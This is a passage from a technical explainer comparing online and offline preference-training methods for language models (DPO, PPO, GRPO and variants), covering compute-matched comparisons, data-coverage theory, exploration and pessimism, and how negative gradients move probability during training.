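The researchers tuned DPO less than PPO. They tried several batch sizes for DPO and varied beta between 0.05 and 0.2, which barely changed its dialogue score, but they used only one learning rate. DPO trained for two epochs on dialogue and one on code, while PPO trained for five on dialogue and sixteen on code, and they kept the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation data. Longer training had made DPO worse on code, so sixteen epochs would not have helped it. Still, the experiment doesn't establish that PPO beats DPO when both are tuned.

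### Did the margin survive?

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), a benchmark by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, summarizes earlier experiments on the Tülu series of open models. In those experiments, PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks, a much smaller advantage than it had on competitive programming. Larger reward models and synthetic preference data also improved results.

The next models in the series reversed this result. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared methods on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences over responses from many models, starting from an early fine-tuned checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B. PPO's reward model was trained on the same dataset. Before preference training, the checkpoint averaged 55.7 across a set of benchmarks. Plain DPO scored 55.2 and the better of two PPO runs scored 55.5, so neither improved on the checkpoint. *Length-normalized* DPO, which divides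 each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, scored highest, at 57.3.

But the developers tried only two settings of PPO and six of length-normalized DPO, whose scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. Training DPO for one epoch instead of three, with the same learning rate and beta, added 3.9 points. The range across DPO settings was several times as large as the difference between the two methods, so PPO might have matched DPO with a few more attempts.

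Spangher and colleagues tried to remove this problem by giving every algorithm the same tuning budget. They tested seventeen algorithms on Gemma 2B models. For each algorithm, they chose three hyperparameters and tried three values of each, which makes 27 combinations. The project took more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The consistent leaders were DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N cloning (a kind of filtered fine-tuning) and REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping), but not PPO.

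This result seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, but the DPO in this benchmark is online. The result is therefore evidence more about the loss than about the sampling, and it suggests that PPO's added complexity may not be worthwhile once DPO also samples online. It is weak evidence for a precise ranking, because the 7B model that judged the responses was right only about 70% of the time. The best learning rate was also often the lowest one tested, so an even lower one might have changed the order.

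Whether PPO beats GRPO also depends on settings. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares GRPO with three versions of PPO across a range of batch sizes. On short mathematics problems, GRPO beat one version at batch sizes of about 1,000 and above, and matched the other two at the largest batch sizes. In a simulated running task with long episodes, two versions of PPO stayed ahead of GRPO. A value network is probably worth using when episodes are long and a single final score gives little information about which steps helped, but a comparison at one batch size could make either method look better.

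*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 models in a shared codebase on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO's preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems, while the GRPO variant sampled four new answers to each problem. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, a gap far larger than the variation between random seeds.

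Some of that gap comes from DPO being a weak baseline here. Plain SFT on reference solutions scored 54.4%, so online training beat the best offline method by only 3.6 points. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored slightly lower than DPO, 32.5% to 34.0%. On MATH, a harder test the models had not trained on, the 1.5B models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mostly on the trained task, especially where the score depends on giving the answer in the right format.

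Results for online methods varied widely in this study too. Two other versions of the GRPO loss scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B, the second after its training went badly wrong. Li ran no online methods at 3B or 7B, and the offline methods ranked in nearly the reverse order at 7B as at 1.5B, so the nine-point gap is not a good guide to larger models.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested an 8B model and found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally, and both clearly beat offline DPO. The later results suggest that online training often keeps an advantage, but they give little support to the idea that PPO's loss is the reason. All of these models are small by current standards.

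### What should a comparison hold equal?

An online method can win simply because it uses more resources, and there are several ways to rule that out.

Matching the *preference labels* means training DPO and the reward model on the same comparisons. This shows which method makes better use of human judgments, which matters when labeling is the main expense. But once trained, the reward model can score any number of new responses, so the online method may still do far more training.

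Whether matching *gradient steps* is fair depends on what each step contains. With the same number of prompts per step, GRPO with eight samples per prompt trains on four times as many responses as DPO with two. Matching *sampled tokens* would fix this when both methods are online, but offline DPO's count is zero unless one includes the tokens generated to build its dataset.

*GPU-hours* include all the computation, but they also depend on how well engineers optimized each program. Equal *tuning effort* can mean the same number of trials or the same amount of compute. With the same amount of compute, a method that uses more compute per trial gets fewer trials.

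These measures can rank the same methods differently. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports them separately for three online methods. For each prompt, XPO generates 16 responses and needs 16 judge evaluations, INPO generates 8 and needs 20, and DENPO generates 8 and needs 16 but trains in two stages instead of one. Which method is cheapest therefore depends on the prices of generation, judging and training.

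### The cost of one prompt

*sGPO* (2026) uses the standard approximation that a forward pass, in which the model reads or writes a token, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, while the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, takes about four. To compare compute roughly, we can count one forward pass over a whole response as one unit. A training update on that response, which requires both passes, then takes three units.

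We assume that all responses have the same length, that the reward model and reference model are as large as the policy, that each response gets one update, and that the two samples in online DPO form a usable pair. We leave out the compute needed to process the prompt, train the reward model and, for now, create the offline dataset.

| Forward passes or equivalent, for one prompt | Offline DPO | Online DPO, two samples | GRPO, eight samples |
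|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Scoring with the reward model | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Reading with the reference model | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Updating the policy | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 48 |

For an 8B policy and responses of 500 tokens, one unit is 8 trillion operations, so the totals are 64 trillion for offline DPO, 96 trillion for online DPO and 384 trillion for GRPO. Online DPO uses only 50% more compute than offline DPO. GRPO uses six times as much as offline DPO, mostly because it trains on eight responses per prompt instead of two. Per response, GRPO and online DPO use the same amount.

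If a program checks the answers, scoring takes almost no compute, and the totals for the online methods fall to 10 and 40. That agrees with *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which counts ten operations per parameter per token for GRPO, or five units per response. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that PPO must also run forward and backward passes through its value network. If that network is as large as the policy, updating it adds three units, and PPO's total is about nine per response. But PPO can work with one response per prompt, while GRPO needs a group of them.

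Offline data can also take compute to create. If the starting policy writes the two responses and a reward model scores them, creating the pair takes 4 units, and one epoch of offline DPO then takes 12 in total, the same as online DPO. Offline DPO saves compute when it reuses the pair. Over three epochs, an offline run that stores the reference model's probabilities takes 4 + 2 + 18 = 24 units, compared with 36 for online DPO with new samples each epoch.

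In practice, online methods take longer than their operation counts suggest, because generation is slow per operation. A model can score all 500 tokens of a finished response at once, but it has to generate them one at a time, and the hardware spends much of that time moving the model's weights through memory. If generation takes ten times as long per operation as the rest of the work, offline DPO still takes 8 units of time, but online DPO takes 30 and GRPO takes 120.

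Measurements suggest that the overhead can be large. The GRPO run in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* used about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to train a 3B model and took 5.7 hours on eight GPUs. That is under 3 trillion operations per second per GPU, while modern data-center chips can perform hundreds of trillions, so some of the time may have gone to work that the count leaves out. Li reports that GRPO cost 46 times as much as the offline methods at 0.5B. At 1.5B, GRPO took about six times as long as SFT and used two GPUs instead of one.

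### Which published comparisons match compute?

Most experiments that show PPO or GRPO beating offline DPO on language tasks don't explicitly match the resources each method uses. The table includes two studies from outside language because they match resources more explicitly. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO for an image generator and counts the time spent generating and scoring images in DPO's budget. The other study is the protein experiment in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*.

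| Comparison | What it holds equal | Does it match training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The source of feedback within most tasks | No. PPO trains for many more epochs |
| *Tulu 3* | Starting model and preference dataset | No. Epochs and the number of settings also differ |
| Spangher and colleagues | Starting model, reward model and tuning budget | It fixes a compute budget per algorithm, but its DPO is online |
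| Li | Starting model, training problems, optimizer and learning rate | No. GRPO costs many times more |
| *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* | Number of labels | No |
| *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* | Time for generation, scoring and training | Yes, to within about 13% |
| *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* | GPU-hours | Nearly, in single runs, but all the methods are online |

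A fair test would start every method from the same checkpoint and train the reward model on exactly the pairs that offline DPO uses. Each method would have the same budget of GPU-hours, including any spent on training the reward model or generating responses for the offline dataset. Each would also get the same compute for tuning and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and the final evaluation would use new prompts. Including online DPO alongside offline DPO and PPO or GRPO would help separate the effect of sampling from that of the loss.

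It is hard to decide how to use the compute time that offline DPO leaves spare. Training for more epochs may harm performance, which fell from 57.3 to 53.4 in *Tulu 3*. The time could instead go to training a larger policy, or to generating more responses from the starting model for the reward model to label before training begins. The last option would give the most informative comparison with online training, because both methods would then have the same source of preferences and similar amounts of data.

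Such a test also needs repeated runs. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) is a useful example. It compares versions of GRPO at matched compute, using preregistered comparisons with 12 to 36 random seeds each. Average training times still differed by between −5% and +17%, so a small advantage at "equal compute" can depend on how compute is measured.

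## Why can a fixed dataset mislead preference training?

Even with equal compute, offline training is at a disadvantage because its dataset omits almost every response the model could write. Training still changes the probabilities of the missing responses, since all the probabilities must sum to one. If the data contain no information about a response, nothing in the offline loss stops it from becoming very likely. Researchers call this a *coverage* problem, where coverage is how well the training responses include those that a good policy, or the policy being trained, would produce.

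### Two policies with the same loss

The three-response example from the first section is enough to show the problem. The reference probabilities of a, b and c are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, only a has a reward (of 1), and beta is 1. Suppose the data compare only a with b, and labellers pick a 73% of the time. DPO then reaches its lowest possible loss whenever a is about 2.72 times as likely as b. Many policies meet that condition, including these two:

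| | Optimal policy | Drifted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a | 0.690 | 0.027 |
| Probability of b | 0.254 | 0.010 |
| Probability of c | 0.056 | 0.963 |
| DPO loss | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence from the reference, in nats | 0.12 | 2.07 |
| Expected reward minus KL penalty | 0.57 | −2.04 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

The drifted policy has learned the comparison perfectly, yet it generates c 96% of the time. The DPO loss is the same for both policies because it depends only on the log-ratios of a and b. But KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a few samples from the drifted policy would reveal the problem.

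Whether training drifts this far depends on the model. If each response had its own separate score, gradient descent from the reference would raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's alone. The probabilities of a, b and c would end at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is harmless. But a language model computes all its probabilities from shared weights, so an update on a and b also changes c's score, in a direction that these data don't control. The loss therefore permits the drifted policy, but this example doesn't show how often training reaches one like it.

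### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues generalize this kind of example into a result about offline and online methods in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, and they measure coverage by how many times more likely a response is under another policy than under the reference.

*Global coverage* means that this ratio stays below a constant for every response and every possible policy:

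$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

In effect, the data must include every response that any policy might give. Under *local coverage*, the data need only include responses that policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference might give.

If the reference policy in the example had generated the data, the global constant would be 10, because a policy that always writes c gives it ten times its reference probability. A policy within 0.12 nats of the reference can write c at most about 27% of the time, so the local constant at that distance is about 2.7. For a language model, the gap between the two constants can be very large, because the reference gives most long strings a tiny probability.

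Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference model gives the third of three responses zero probability. They assume DPO learns implicit rewards for the other two that are only slightly too low. This makes those two responses slightly less likely than they should be, and the leftover probability goes to the third. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, however small the error. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but the table above shows that the result can still be bad.

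Online RLHF needs only local coverage. Let e be the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's responses. The shortfall from the best possible policy is then at most proportional to

$$C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{e}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{e}\ \text{ for online RLHF}$$

If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the local constant applies to policies within 2R/β of the reference. This limit follows from the formula for the optimum. In the example, online RLHF would produce the drifted policy only if the reward model scored c about 5 points above a. If c could score no higher than a, then in the worst case c would get 14% of the probability and the policy would be about 0.10 nats from the reference.

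The result therefore depends both on sampling, which lets online RLHF measure and penalize its actual KL divergence, and on the reward model's scores being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model would make RLHF fail on the same counterexample. They defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

The guarantee can also be very weak. With scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the KL limit is 20 nats. A policy at that limit can make a response almost 500 million times as likely as under the reference. At such settings, local coverage may be barely easier to achieve than global coverage.

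### Sampling without labels

If the missing KL control is what hurts DPO, one could add it without going fully online. Song and colleagues do this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The DPO loss uses the offline pairs, while the KL term uses new responses sampled from the current policy at each step. The update lowers the probability of responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the reference policy. The method needs no labels for these responses and no reward model.

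In the three-response example, the KL term would determine which of the policies with equal DPO loss HyPO learns. With a small λ, HyPO would give the three responses probabilities of about 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. The KL term would prevent the drift, but c would still have about twice its optimal probability because unlabelled samples contain no information about its reward.

The researchers compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using three random seeds:

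| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

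These experiments suggest that some of the benefit of sampling comes from KL control alone. KL control probably doesn't explain all of it, since HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below PPO's. HyPO also doesn't obviously use less compute than online DPO. By the count in the previous section, one online sample per prompt would raise DPO's compute from 8 units to 13, compared with 12 for online DPO. HyPO does save memory, because it has no reward model to load.

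### How one round improves the next

The analysis above treats coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy. In online training, coverage changes because the policy that generates the data keeps changing. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, a labeller compares the two responses in each pair, and DPO fits the next policy to that batch.

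Their main result needs several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labeller's choices follow the true preferences.
- Each policy multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of known features, then rescales them. The target policy is one of these policies.
- The target's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Coverage worsens with distance from the target in a sufficiently regular way.

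Here, a policy covers the target well if the features of its responses vary in every way that those of the target's responses do. Let C(r) be the worst coverage constant of any policy whose weights lie within distance r of the target's. "Local" now means near the target, whereas Song and colleagues used it to mean near the reference.

If a policy at distance r writes n pairs, the next policy's distance is, with high probability, at most

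$$r_{\text{next}} = \sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r)}{n}}$$

where A collects the other constants and a logarithmic term. Getting closer to the target reduces C, which makes the next batch more informative, which brings the policy closer again.

Suppose the starting distance is 3, C(r) takes its largest possible value of $e^{2r}$, and A/n is 0.01. The bound then falls quickly:

| Rounds completed | Distance from the target | Coverage constant for the next batch |
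|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

If the starting policy had written all five batches, the same formula would give a distance of 0.90. Reaching 0.11 would take about 315 batches written by the starting policy.

Guaranteeing improvement requires a large enough batch. With batches a third as large, the bound after one round would be 3.48, which is worse than the starting distance. Kim and colleagues show that the batch size must exceed a threshold roughly proportional to the starting policy's coverage constant. Above that threshold, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the number of samples per batch.

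They also prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm whose labelled pairs all come from the base policy. In the worst case, the error is at least proportional to √(C/n), where C is the base policy's coverage constant and n is the number of pairs. The proof uses a base policy that rarely generates the responses the learner most needs. To reach an error of ε, such a learner needs on the order of C/ε² pairs, while online DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R is the starting distance. Online training still needs many pairs for high precision, but poor starting coverage no longer multiplies the 1/ε² term.

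This explains well why online training wins when the labeller has real knowledge of the new responses, as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. It fits poorly with the puzzle in which a reward model learns only from the offline pairs. The lower bound applies to that reward model too, because all its labels come from the original responses. If the reward model then labels the online samples, the policy can converge quickly, but it converges to the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes.

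The experiments use an existing reward model as the labeller. On summarization, Kim and colleagues trained a small Pythia model with DPO, either for five online rounds or for five offline epochs on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the online policy kept improving, while the offline policy levelled off early and then got worse. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 started at 32.0%. It rose to 41.3% after three offline epochs, compared with 45.4% after three online rounds.

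Each comparison uses the same labeller and starting data for its online and offline runs, which is a strength. But the online runs also received new responses and labels each round. To separate the effect of better coverage from that of more data, one would have to give the offline run an equal number of labelled pairs from the starting policy.

A fixed dataset can also help if its responses are well chosen. Kim and colleagues design a sampler that mixes the current policy's responses with a fixed set chosen to vary as much as possible in feature space. In theory, this removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage and needs only two rounds. Building the fixed set requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, so for now the method is mainly a proof of principle.

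### Seeking out unfamiliar responses

Ordinary online training explores only by chance. If the starting policy almost never writes the best response, training may never sample it, so no label can reward it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can happen with only two possible responses. In their example, online DPO has a substantial chance of staying well short of the optimum for at least $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with one labelled pair per round. This bound is about 134,000 rounds for a beta of 0.01, but only about six for a beta of 0.05, a common setting. The result therefore matters mainly when developers set beta low to let the policy move far from the reference.

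The proposed remedy, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. Each round samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. Training minimizes the DPO loss plus a small multiple of the log-probability of the reference policy's responses. The extra term moves probability away from familiar responses and towards ones that the data haven't yet ruled out.

In the three-response example, this bonus would break the tie in favour of the drifted policy. The policy would then write c and receive labels for it, and once c had lost repeatedly to a, the DPO loss would make c less likely. This strategy is known as *optimism*, because the learner treats an unknown response as promising until it has evidence to the contrary. It requires a labeller that can judge c. If a reward model were trained only on comparisons of a and b, its score for c would be unreliable, and the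 policy could end up exploiting errors in that score.

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of samples XPO needs depends on how well the best possible data distribution would cover the policies, even if the reference covers them poorly. In their three-round experiment on an 8B Llama 3 model, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Iterative DPO scored 27.3% and 24.9%. They warn that changing the random seed can shift these scores by 3 to 4 points, so gains of about 2 points are weak evidence that the bonus helps.

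### Staying with familiar responses

Without new labels, exploration can't correct its own errors, so a safer strategy is *pessimism*, which discounts the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. The KL penalty is meant to do something similar, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is too weak.

Suppose the reference writes a response once in a million times and the new policy writes it 10% of the time. This adds only about 1.15 nats to the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence rises by thousands because it depends on the average probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the responses the model learned from. A chi-squared penalty therefore rises with the uncertainty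 in the rewards.

χPO makes one small change to DPO. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy under DPO's objective can make a response about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, compared with at most roughly 11 times under χPO's objective.

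One of their examples has four responses. The reference usually writes either a decent response worth 0.5 or a worthless one. It also has two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. If neither rare response appears in the data, the learner can't tell which is good and may guess wrong. With each rare response at a probability of 5% and beta at 0.1, the two methods respond to the same wrong guess as follows:

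| | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the decent response | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Probability of the bad rare response | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Expected true reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

In this small case, raising DPO's beta to 0.5 would increase its expected reward to about 0.33, so tuning beta would close most of the gap. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version, DPO fails for every choice of beta.

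In general, χPO can provably compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a model class that contains the right policy, and a limit on the range of implicit rewards. Without the last assumption, χPO's loss would still leave the probability of c undetermined in the three-response example. If preferences don't follow a reward, for instance because they form a cycle, no offline algorithm can have such a guarantee.

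The researchers tested χPO on summarization with a 1B Pythia model, using GPT-4o as judge:

| Beta | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the standard setting (first row) is within the noise. Pessimism made training much more tolerant of bad settings but hardly raised the best result, so these results give little reason to expect it to close the gap with online training.

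### Gaps that coverage does not explain

Poor coverage can't fully explain why offline training does worse than online training. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data from an online run, offline training with the IPO loss usually still did much worse, even though its dataset contained every response from that run. The theories in this section assume that the learner finds the best fit to its data. Under that assumption, shuffling shouldn't matter, because the best fit doesn't depend on the order of the data.

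Another test by Tang and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with the analysis by Kim and colleagues. In that analysis, each new policy depends only on the latest batch, so a fresh model trained on the last batch alone should do as well as the online one. Yet when Tang and colleagues trained the starting policy on pairs from the final online policy, it barely improved. The discrepancy may arise because the analysis assumes known, shared features. With such features, learning which of two excellent responses is better also shows how much worse the mediocre ones are, but a real network may not generalize this way.

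Generalization can also make up for missing responses. Song and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 responses with 16 features and trained a policy with DPO on comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among those 50, but DPO still made it more likely, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit reward, which would help explain why HyPO still trails PPO. They also note that their analysis is statistical and does not cover optimization, or how training arrives at one policy rather than another.

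## What does pushing down bad responses contribute?

Theories of coverage describe the policy that best fits the data, but developers usually stop training well before reaching it. In practice, results depend on how quickly a method moves probability and which responses receive it. The negative gradient, which lowers the probability of bad responses, affects both, so it might explain some of the success of online training.

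Tajwar and colleagues tried to separate the effect of negative gradients from the effect of sampling. They sorted the common methods by three properties. One of these is sample reuse, which means making more than one update on the same response.

| Method | Samples from the current policy? | Reuses samples? | Negative gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
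| DPO and IPO | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | No | Not applicable | No |
| Best-of-N and RWR, offline | No | Not applicable | No |
| Best-of-N and RWR, online | Yes | Yes | No |

Like PPO, REINFORCE lowers the probability of responses that score below a baseline. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) instead imitates all the sampled responses, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher rewards.

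### Varying one factor at a time

The simplest test used a made-up vocabulary of 100 tokens, ten-token responses, and a known reward for each token. In the easy version, the reward peaks at token 20, which the reference policy produces often. In the hard version, it peaks at token 70, which the reference policy produces about an eighth as often, so the ideal ten-token response is roughly a billion times less likely than in the easy version.

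One offline policy learned to imitate the best of ten samples. Adding a term that lowered the probability of the other nine made the policy perform much better in both versions, and about as well as offline IPO. The training data stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the negative gradient. In the easy version, though, RWR came fairly close to IPO without any negative gradient.

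Fresh samples helped too. With a fixed amount of data, drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches rarely, especially in the hard version.

Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models to control response length. The true reward depended only on length, but the policies had to learn it from preference pairs or from a reward model fitted to those pairs.

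| Task | Best length | Are the best responses likely under the reference policy? | Do the training pairs resemble its responses? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | The dataset's average, 203 | Yes | Yes | Neither sampling nor negative gradients made much difference |
| Min Length | As short as possible | No | Yes | Both helped |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | No | Mostly not | Both helped |

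In Skew Length, the researchers shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data, so the pairs included good responses that the reference policy would rarely write.

The final results and training times cover three of the four combinations of sampling and negative gradient:

| Method | Sampling | Negative gradient | Reward, hard toy problem | Final length, Min Length | Final length, Skew Length |
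|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO or DPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 in 1.3 hours | 11.8 ± 14.0 in 0.12 hours |
| Online RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 ± 36.7 in 15.5 hours | 15.8 ± 9.3 in 15.5 hours |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 ± 25.4 in 4.8 hours | 15.8 ± 11.1 in 7.3 hours |
| Online IPO or DPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 in 0.4 hours | 0.0 in 0.4 hours |

In Min Length, offline DPO did as well as online DPO, so a negative gradient was enough without on-policy sampling. Sampling without a negative gradient did far worse. In Skew Length, only online DPO reliably reached the shortest length. PPO has both properties and still did badly on the length tasks, so something else about the loss must also be important. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from each batch with a contrastive loss because the signal is stronger and less noisy.

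Online DPO also finished Min Length in less than a third of the time offline DPO took. This speedup is unlikely to hold for ordinary chat, because responses in Min Length take less time to generate as training succeeds.

Some reuse of samples was harmless. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, probably because it limits the effect of stale samples. Online best-of-N improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many.

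On realistic preference data, fresher samples raised the gold reward for RWR and REINFORCE with a 1.4B Pythia model. Offline DPO improved on its starting policy much more than fine-tuning on the preferred responses did, both in that setting and with a 7B Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. But the researchers tested online DPO only on the toy problem and the length tasks, so the evidence for their claim that sampling and negative gradients have complementary benefits comes from tasks with very simple rewards.

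### Covering all the good responses, or committing to a few

Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits with the two directions of KL divergence. Let p be the policy in training and q the target, such as the optimal policy. The forward and reverse divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The forward divergence is large when the policy almost never generates a response that is common under the target. Minimizing it therefore spreads probability over all the good responses, which is called *mode-covering*. The reverse divergence averages over the policy's own responses, so missing a good response increases it only a little, while generating a bad one often increases it a lot. Minimizing it tends to concentrate probability on some of the good responses, which is called *mode-seeking*.

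The derivation in the first section implies that optimizing the usual RLHF objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse divergence from the optimal policy. Offline methods that only imitate minimize a forward divergence from a reweighted version of the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues also class online imitation as mode-seeking, but in their proof they assume, rather than show, that it has the same objective as reinforcement learning.

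Given enough training, both divergences lead to the same target if the policy can represent it. They differ along the way. If each response has its own score, one gradient step of size η changes the log-probabilities by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)+\text{const}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p(y)\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]+\text{const}$$

Here is one step of size 1 when two responses are equally good but one is more likely to begin with:

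| | Good response A | Good response B | Poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the step | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Target | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| After a forward-KL step | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| After a reverse-KL step | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The forward step reduces A's lead over B from a ratio of 5 to 4.6, while the reverse step increases it to 6.3.

Tajwar and colleagues prove that the reverse divergence redistributes probability more aggressively than the forward divergence in some cases. Suppose two responses both have probability 0.4, and the target gives them 0.3 and 0.01. A reverse step then separates their log-probabilities by 1.36η, and a forward step separates them by 0.29η. But if both responses start at 0.01, the reverse step separates them by only 0.034η, because its update is proportional to the response's current probability.

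So mode-seeking methods aren't faster in general, since the forward step in the table moves more probability to the good responses. The theorem also doesn't explain why sampling helped most when the best responses were unlikely, because a reverse step is weakest in that case. In the length tasks, the policy probably reached the best responses gradually, as learning to write somewhat shorter responses made very short ones more likely. The theorem can't account for this because it gives every response an independent score.

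### Lowering a response that the model would not write

A contrastive loss also tends to move probability towards responses that are already likely, which Tajwar and colleagues consider part of its mode-seeking advantage. This can be harmful when the losing response is unlikely.

Suppose three responses have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A softmax computes these from the responses' scores by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. One gradient step of size 1 to lower a response's log-probability adds each response's current probability to its score, then subtracts 1 from the score of the response being lowered.

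| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After lowering the first | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| After lowering the third | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Pushing down the first response makes both of the others more likely. Pushing down the third raises the second response's score by 0.2 but the first's by 0.7, so the second still becomes less likely.

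For small steps there is a simple rule. If the update lowers response i, another response j gains probability only when

$$p_i+p_j>\sum_k p_k^2$$

The sum on the right is 0.54 here. If the update lowers the third response, the left side for the second response is 0.3, so the second response also becomes less likely. If it lowers the first response instead, the left side is 0.9 and the second response becomes more likely. A language model often gives one next token nearly all the probability, which makes the sum close to 1. Lowering an unlikely token then reduces the probability of almost every token except the most likely one.

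Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a *squeezing effect* that occurs when training pushes down a response. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the lowered response always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains it. The remaining responses have no such guarantee, but they usually lose more probability when the distribution is more peaked and the lowered response is less likely.

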